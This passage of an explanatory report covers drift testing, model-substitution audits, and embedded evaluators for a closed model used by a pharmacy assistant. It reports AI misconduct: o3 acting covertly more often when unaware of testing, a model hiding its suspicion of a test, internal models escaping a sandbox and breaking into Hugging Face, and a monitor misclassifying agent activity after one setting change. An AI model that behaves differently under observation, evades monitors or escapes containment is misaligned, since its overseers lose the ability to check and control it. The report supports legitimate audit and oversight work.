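If old replies match one another at 70% of positions on average, new replies do the same, and old replies match new ones at 65%, MMD² is 0.70 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.10. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero.

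The choice of similarity score affects what the test can detect. A score that counts only identical replies would eventually reveal any difference, but it needs a huge sample because two long replies are hardly ever identical. *Model Equality Testing* favours looser comparisons of characters when samples are small, although these can miss some changes completely.

With an open model, an auditor can generate the first set of replies from the published weights. The pharmacy can't do this for a closed model, so it has to use replies it stored earlier. It can learn that the model has changed since then, but not whether the stored replies came from the model the provider advertised.

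For an assistant that uses tools, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the assistant's choice of tool instead of the text of its reply. Two replies count as similar only if they come from the same type of prompt and the assistant chose the same option in both. For a single type of prompt, MMD² is then the sum of the squared changes in each option's share. Suppose that, when customers ask about combining medicines, the assistant used to consult the interaction table 90% of the time, search the web 8% of the time and answer directly 2% of the time. If the shares are now 80%, 15% and 5%, MMD² is 0.10² + 0.07² + 0.03², or about 0.016. This version suits the pharmacy well because the pharmacy needs to catch a model that skips the interaction table.

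The pharmacy's chance of noticing depends on how many replies it samples. The table shows the chance of detecting a fall in the share of replies that consult the pharmacy's table. It assumes a standard comparison of two percentages that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

| Replies on each date | Fall from 90% to 80% | Fall from 90% to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 11% |
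| 100 | 51% | 19% |
| 200 | 80% | 33% |
| 700 | over 99% | 81% |

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a daily check, since it would produce about 18 false alarms a year. At 0.1%, the pharmacy could expect about one every three years. It would then need about 430 replies on each date, instead of 200, for an 80% chance of detecting the larger fall. Those 430 replies cost about $11, so a daily check would cost about $4,000 a year. A weekly check costs a seventh as much but can leave a change unnoticed for days.

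The model may have changed even if the test detects nothing. With 50 replies, the test would miss the larger fall 71% of the time. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) instead presents a test for showing that any difference is small. The tester chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and assumes that the real difference is bigger. The tester declares the two samples equivalent only if the data contradict that assumption. This takes a lot of data. If 180 of 200 replies consult the table on both dates, the true shares could still differ by about 5 points in either direction, so the pharmacy couldn't claim equivalence within 3 points.

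### Cheaper versions under the same name

A company that hosts a model might also save money by serving a cheaper substitute without telling customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this for hosts of open models. A customer might pay for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and get the 70-billion one, or a quantized copy, whose weights the host has rounded to save memory.

A dishonest host can make a swap hard to detect. It might recognise popular benchmark questions and send only those to the full model, or substitute the cheaper model for a random fraction of requests. Suppose the full model consults the interaction table 90% of the time and the cheaper model 80%. If the host swaps every request, the pharmacy needs 200 replies on each date for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the host swaps one request in ten, the overall share falls by one percentage point, and the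 pharmacy needs nearly 15,000 replies on each date for the same chance.

When the weights are public, an auditor can use a more sensitive test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor collects one reply per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the API's reply among the local ones. Every rank is equally likely if both come from the same model, so if the API's replies keep ranking near the top or bottom, something differs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs* applies the test to quantized, further-trained and completely replaced models, and notes that methods for identifying a model by its writing style fail to detect quantized copies.

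The pharmacy can't run this test on a closed model, because it has no copy of the model. But if it rents its guard model from a hosting company, the test works on the guard. A rounded copy of the guard could give different verdicts near the threshold, and the pharmacy couldn't detect this from the closed model's behaviour.

There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google secretly serve cheaper models under the same name. Fable 5's rerouting was public, but a disclosed switch affects the pharmacy the same way as a secret one if nobody on its staff reads about it.

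### What to settle in the contract

Some of these problems are easier to solve with a contract than with statistics. A clause that promises notice of new model versions would not have covered the classifier changes in July and August, because the version was still Fable 5. The pharmacy should also ask for notice of changes to filters, thresholds and fallback models, including the date each change reaches the cloud platform it uses. A right to stay on a fixed version is much less useful if it covers only the weights, since these other parts could still change.

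When someone discovers a dangerous jailbreak, a provider has good reason to change its classifier that day, because waiting 30 days for customers to retest would leave the jailbreak open. Same-day notice with a description of what changed is a more realistic request. No clause would have kept Fable 5 available under the export controls, so the pharmacy also needs a second model that has already passed its tests.

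Safety testing needs written permission, because a batch of test prompts looks like a real attack. Anthropic's public programme for researchers to report jailbreaks covers cybersecurity but not medical advice. The written permission should name the testers' account and specify whether the provider will apply the same safeguards to it as to the live product. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including test prompts, customers' questions and traffic through other companies' clouds. A pharmacy that handles health information has to tell its customers about this.

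The terms may also restrict using a surrogate. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic says that using Claude to develop competing models violates its terms of service. A small model trained on Claude's answers and used only to test the pharmacy's filters doesn't compete with Claude in any ordinary sense. But Anthropic's classifiers screen for distillation and cannot detect what the answers are for. If they flag the requests and the pharmacy has switched fallback on, Opus will supply some of the answers, and the surrogate will partly imitate the wrong model. The pharmacy should get the provider's agreement first and discard every training example that came from a different model.

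### A retesting routine

Providers test on a scale that no deployer can match. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. But nobody except the pharmacy will test whether its own wrapper stops its own assistant from approving a dangerous combination of drugs. A workable routine has five parts:

1. **Record a baseline at launch.** The pharmacy stores the attack success rate and the false-alarm rate, each with and without the wrapper, along with the raw replies for the two-sample test. It does this for the main model and for every fallback model.
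2. **Watch the live system daily.** The response already names the model that answered and gives the category of any refusal, so counting these costs nothing. If the fallback's share of answers jumps from 3% to 12% overnight, a classifier has probably changed. The two-sample test runs alongside, daily or weekly.
3. **Rerun the fixed tests after any alarm or announcement.** Cisco, which sells security products, recommends holding back a deployment if attack success rises by more than 3 percentage points for any of the most effective attack types. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, the pharmacy needs about 1,060 attack prompts before and after the change. Running them with and without the wrapper costs about $55. An equally large set of real, harmless questions shows whether false alarms have risen.
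4. **Repeat the adaptive test on a schedule,** perhaps every three months, and after any change to the wrapper. Attacks that succeed join the fixed set, so that later runs show whether an old weakness has come back. OpenAI keeps such a set for its own models.
5. **Replace some of the prompts each time.** A filter that the pharmacy has adjusted until it passes the same 1,000 prompts may have learned those prompts and little else. A portion of the set should therefore stay unused until the final check.

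A deployer can shorten the evaluation with optstop, a tool published by AISI that stops testing where results are precise enough and continues where they are uncertain. Stopping as soon as the results look good would bias them in the wrapper's favour.

The pharmacy also has to decide in advance what to do if a retest fails, since it may fail on a Friday night. It could have the assistant send every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist, stop the assistant from placing orders, or switch it to the second model. Any of these is better than keeping the old wrapper around a model it no longer fits while the staff look for a cause.

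## What an outside auditor can certify

Because the pharmacy has an interest in passing its own tests, a regulator, an insurer or a hospital that wants to use the assistant may ask for an outside auditor's certification. What the auditor can honestly certify depends on how much the pharmacy and the provider let the auditor see.

### Three claims an auditor might sign

An auditor could make any of these claims about the assistant:

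- It failed in these cases.
- Its safeguard meets a stated rate on a stated test.
- It is safe.

The auditor needs only chat access to show that the assistant failed. Suppose the auditor asks about 40 drug combinations and the assistant wrongly approves two. A record of both conversations, with the date, account and interface, is enough to prove the failure, because those two answers would be wrong whatever an inspection of the model found.

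A claim about a rate requires more control over the test. An auditor might write, "From December 1 to 5, 2026, we sent 1,000 attack prompts through the pharmacy's chat window, and two pharmacists judged three of the answers dangerous." If the prompts are independent, the true rate for attacks of that kind is below about 0.8% with 95% confidence. The pharmacy must not have seen the prompts beforehand, and the figure may no longer hold once the provider changes the model or its filters. The figure also describes the whole system. To certify that the pharmacy's own filter blocks 95% of attacks, the auditor has to test that filter separately, because a block and a refusal by the model can look the same in the chat window.

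The pharmacy controls everything outside the closed model, so it can give the auditor its filters, thresholds, logs and ordering software. The auditor can then read the code that limits deliveries to the address on file and certify that nothing the model writes can send an order elsewhere. This is the strongest statement anyone can make about a product built on a closed model, but it covers only one kind of harm.

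To certify that the assistant is safe, an auditor would have to show that it responds safely to every message it could receive. Tests can reveal an unsafe response, but passing them doesn't prove that there are none. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black-box system without further assumptions. Access to the model's internals gives an auditor better evidence, but nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly enough to prove that it is safe.

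### The case for more than an API

Casper and colleagues sort audits by what the auditor can reach.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks borrowed from open models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as log-probabilities | Attacks guided by those numbers |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model without copying its weights | Attacks that use gradients, study of activations, further training |
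| White-box | The weights themselves | The same analyses, without going through the developer's interface |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

The main objection to API-only audits is that the results depend on what the auditor thinks to ask. Ordinary test questions rarely trigger a back door or other unusual failure. A developer who knows the questions can also correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

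White-box access lets a program use gradients to search for failures directly. Many black-box attacks do this indirectly, by searching on a surrogate model. An auditor can also disturb the model's activations, and a model that still behaves safely has passed a harder test. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can bring back abilities that safety training had hidden, which shows what someone could do with stolen weights.

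Documents help an auditor choose what to test. If everyone who rated a model's answers during training came from one country, the auditor knows which biases to look for. The developer's test results show which areas it has already tested, and its records show whether it knew about a problem and how it responded.

Casper and colleagues use *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show why activations are useful to an auditor. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Through an API, the auditor can only collect examples. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect from the model's internal state whether a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can detect this, the model is very unlikely to be pandering. In practice, the test would seldom provide that reassurance, because any model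 that understands the conversation probably represents the user's stated politics, whether or not it panders. A classifier may also fail simply because it is a poor one.

The case for giving auditors access to a model's internals is strongest for image classifiers, where gradients make attacks much more effective. For language models, its proponents accept that some black-box methods are competitive and that people write many of the best attacks by hand. The measured benefit of reading activations ranges from large to none. For the pharmacy's auditor, a list of the provider's filters, thresholds and fallback rules would probably be more useful than the weights.

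### The case for starting with an API

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because any dangerous answer it reveals definitely comes from the system. A flaw found in the training data, by contrast, may never affect an answer. Black-box tests also don't depend on how the developer built the system, so an auditor can run the same questions on two rival models, or on one model before and after an update.

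Black-box tests are also practical because they don't expose trade secrets, are cheap enough to repeat often, and can cover situations that haven't happened yet. Cen and Alur accept that these tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it follows good practice, and can't always supply the evidence a legal claim needs. To fill these gaps, they would add log-probabilities or information from related open models.

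According to both papers, API access is sometimes too little, and they differ mainly on how often an audit should go further. Cen and Alur consider full access to the training process often unnecessary, because nobody can audit on a large scale with a method tailored to each system. Their argument is persuasive for an auditor checking 500 pharmacy assistants, but much less so for the few frontier models behind them, since a flaw in one model could affect every assistant built on it.

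Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. The choice of presumption can decide the verdict. Suppose a rule allows dangerous answers to at most 1% of attack prompts, and an auditor sends 300 prompts and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly overturning the presumption.

| Dangerous answers | Auditor presumes the assistant complies | Auditor presumes it does not |
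|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 to 6 | Pass | Fail |
| 7 or more | Fail | Fail |

With one dangerous answer in 300 prompts, the pharmacy passes if the auditor has to prove a violation but fails if the pharmacy has to prove compliance. To prove compliance with one dangerous answer, it would need a test of at least 473 prompts. A law that sets a limit without saying who has to prove what leaves the auditor to choose between these standards.

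### Testing the system that people use

The results of an API test apply only to the system behind that API. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The test, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, found that 14% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

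Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). The objection is fair in principle, because voters who use Claude's website get any instructions and safeguards Anthropic adds there, and an API test may miss them. But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the inactive safeguards don't explain much of the error rate.

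This supports Cen and Alur's argument, provided the auditor uses the interface the claim is about. A claim about voters has to be tested on Claude's website, and a claim about the pharmacy's assistant in the pharmacy's chat window. A good result on Claude's website would prove nothing about the pharmacy's assistant. The nonprofit could settle the objection without access to Claude's weights because it only needed to show that wrong answers reached users. It could not have shown which safeguard failed, or whether one was switched on.

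A model may also behave differently because it notices the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the audit research institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. Removing thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning raised the rate at which it took covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An API customer can't repeat this experiment because it requires editing the model's reasoning. Even an auditor who can read the reasoning can miss signs that the model suspects a test. On Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's internal tools found such signs at a rate of 6.5%, but the model put the suspicion into words at a rate of only 0.8%.

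Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume a model's awareness of being tested affects every black-box result. Apollo runs such evaluations itself, so it would benefit from deeper access. Its evidence concerns deception, which a model might well hide during a test, but a mistake about two medicines is less likely to disappear because the model detects the audit. Still, an obvious attack prompt could make the model more careful than usual, so the pharmacy's auditor should mix test questions with ones copied from real customers.

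### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators now want to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do serious harm while the developer is still using it internally. Many risks depend on the controls around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. Models may also recognise when they are being tested.

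*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, describes the first two attempts at such assessments. In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, so it was much less likely to check it. METR thought this would have been hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

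The second followed an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a closed test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but didn't get enough access or time. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

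In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that any such arrangement has to answer:

1. What can the evaluators examine?
2. How do they gather information?
3. How long do they stay?
4. When do they come?
5. What terms protect their access and independence?
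6. What can they publish?
7. Who hears about serious problems?

They recommend continuous assessment by auditors who have the same access as employees doing similar work, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Auditors would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if nobody else deals with them.

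Charnock and colleagues focus on how developers use AI internally, including whether the developers' agents can escape controls, so these evaluators would mostly not answer the pharmacy's question. A clean report would be good news for everyone, but it wouldn't show that an assistant gives correct advice about blood-pressure tablets.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the planned work:

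- Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests of alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend.

Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with what Charnock and colleagues recommend on each of their seven questions.

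| Question | Recommendation | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, and alignment | Selected tests of alignment |
| Information | The same access as employees who do similar work | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Length | Continuous | Six weeks |
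| Timing | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Once, from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Terms | Agreed in advance, with protection for independence | No payment from OpenAI, which approves the staff |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | One report; OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay private |
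| Serious problems | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body | OpenAI's executives, then a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted findings |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes much of the reason for having an outside auditor. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise before release. The safety committee will see the results, but nobody outside OpenAI's governance will. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

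Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can talk to OpenAI's employees, but Apollo can publish what the employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

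In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

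By December 4, the dispute included the pilot. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, says OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

How much that matters depends on which claim Apollo is checking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims that a developer makes, and the pilot covers four:

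- Training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' controls.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning that leads to it would be detectable.

If Apollo saw only part of one model's training, it could disprove the first claim with a single clear example but could not confirm it. To check the third claim, Apollo needs records of internal use, which training data can't replace. A developer can therefore make an answerable question unanswerable by narrowing access. Readers would know this had happened only because Apollo secured the right to describe the limits on its access.

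### When the evidence stays private

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how private evidence can change an outsider's judgement. The three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples the company withheld from the public version.

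Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an auditor who had read only the public version would probably have rated it too highly. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, a reason that will stop holding as models improve. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

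Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, veto rights limit what readers can learn from published reviews in general, because if companies could block the worst reviews, the published ones would look reassuring regardless of what the others had found. Requiring evaluators to at least announce each review they begin would reveal which ones were never published.

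METR had much more access for its next assessment of Anthropic, including extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

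Deeper access made the judgement better informed but harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can repeat an API test by sending the same questions and comparing the answers, but readers mostly have to trust METR on its November findings. METR's terms did let it say whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, so readers know where that trust is needed.

### Independence, secrecy, cost and security

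That trust depends on who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions:

- AI companies must not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly.
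- Evaluators should be free to publish, subject to redactions that are limited in time and purpose.
- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators, who need funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees.

The signatories include leaders of organisations that do this work, but the conditions are close to normal practice in financial auditing. OpenAI's pilots only partly meet them. For example, Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and keeps editorial control, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on further access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

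Companies reasonably worry about secrecy. An evaluator in the building may overhear unrelated plans, and a court can force an auditor to hand over findings. A US federal court ordered Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that, while audits are voluntary, only companies that agree to them take on these risks. This is one of the better arguments for requiring audits by law.

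Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep test questions from developers, or the test loses its value. An API doesn't protect the questions, because the provider receives every one and may store it. An auditor who wants an unseen test should therefore treat a set of questions as fully secret only the first time it is used.

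The security risk comes mainly from remote access to a model's internals, which Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine. Anyone who steals an evaluator's login might be able to copy the weights or disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest either an interface that runs an auditor's analyses without releasing the weights, or a secure room at the company. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300. Evaluators could be a smaller risk than staff, because an employee may be free to move straight to a competitor, while a contract can make an evaluator wait. Similarly, some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

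Cost may be harder to reduce, because the company has to vet evaluators, supply equipment and take engineers off other work. Few organisations can do these assessments, and Charnock and colleagues expect some will have to move staff away from pre-release testing. That could leave deployers with fewer independent tests of the models they use.

### What laws and pledges require

As of December 2026, the European Commission has the clearest legal right to inspect a closed model. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which seems broad enough to include white-box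 access. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission had been able to use these powers since August 2, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Appendix 3.5 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Under the Code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes the model's reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations and gradients. Apollo wants guidelines that would give outside evaluators the same access.

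Section 10(d) of Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section. The first audit year is 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. One of the section's requirements is to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find that a company had met its legal duties without judging its models safe. The audit clause also does not specify any particular kind of access to the model.

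The nearest deadline is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have those standards.

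| Instrument | Status | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Access for the European Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Evaluation by independent outsiders |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | A yearly audit of compliance |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31, 2026 | An outside auditor |
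| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges on embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Access on terms that each company negotiates |

None of these gives access to an auditor whom the pharmacy hires, who still sees the closed model only through its API.
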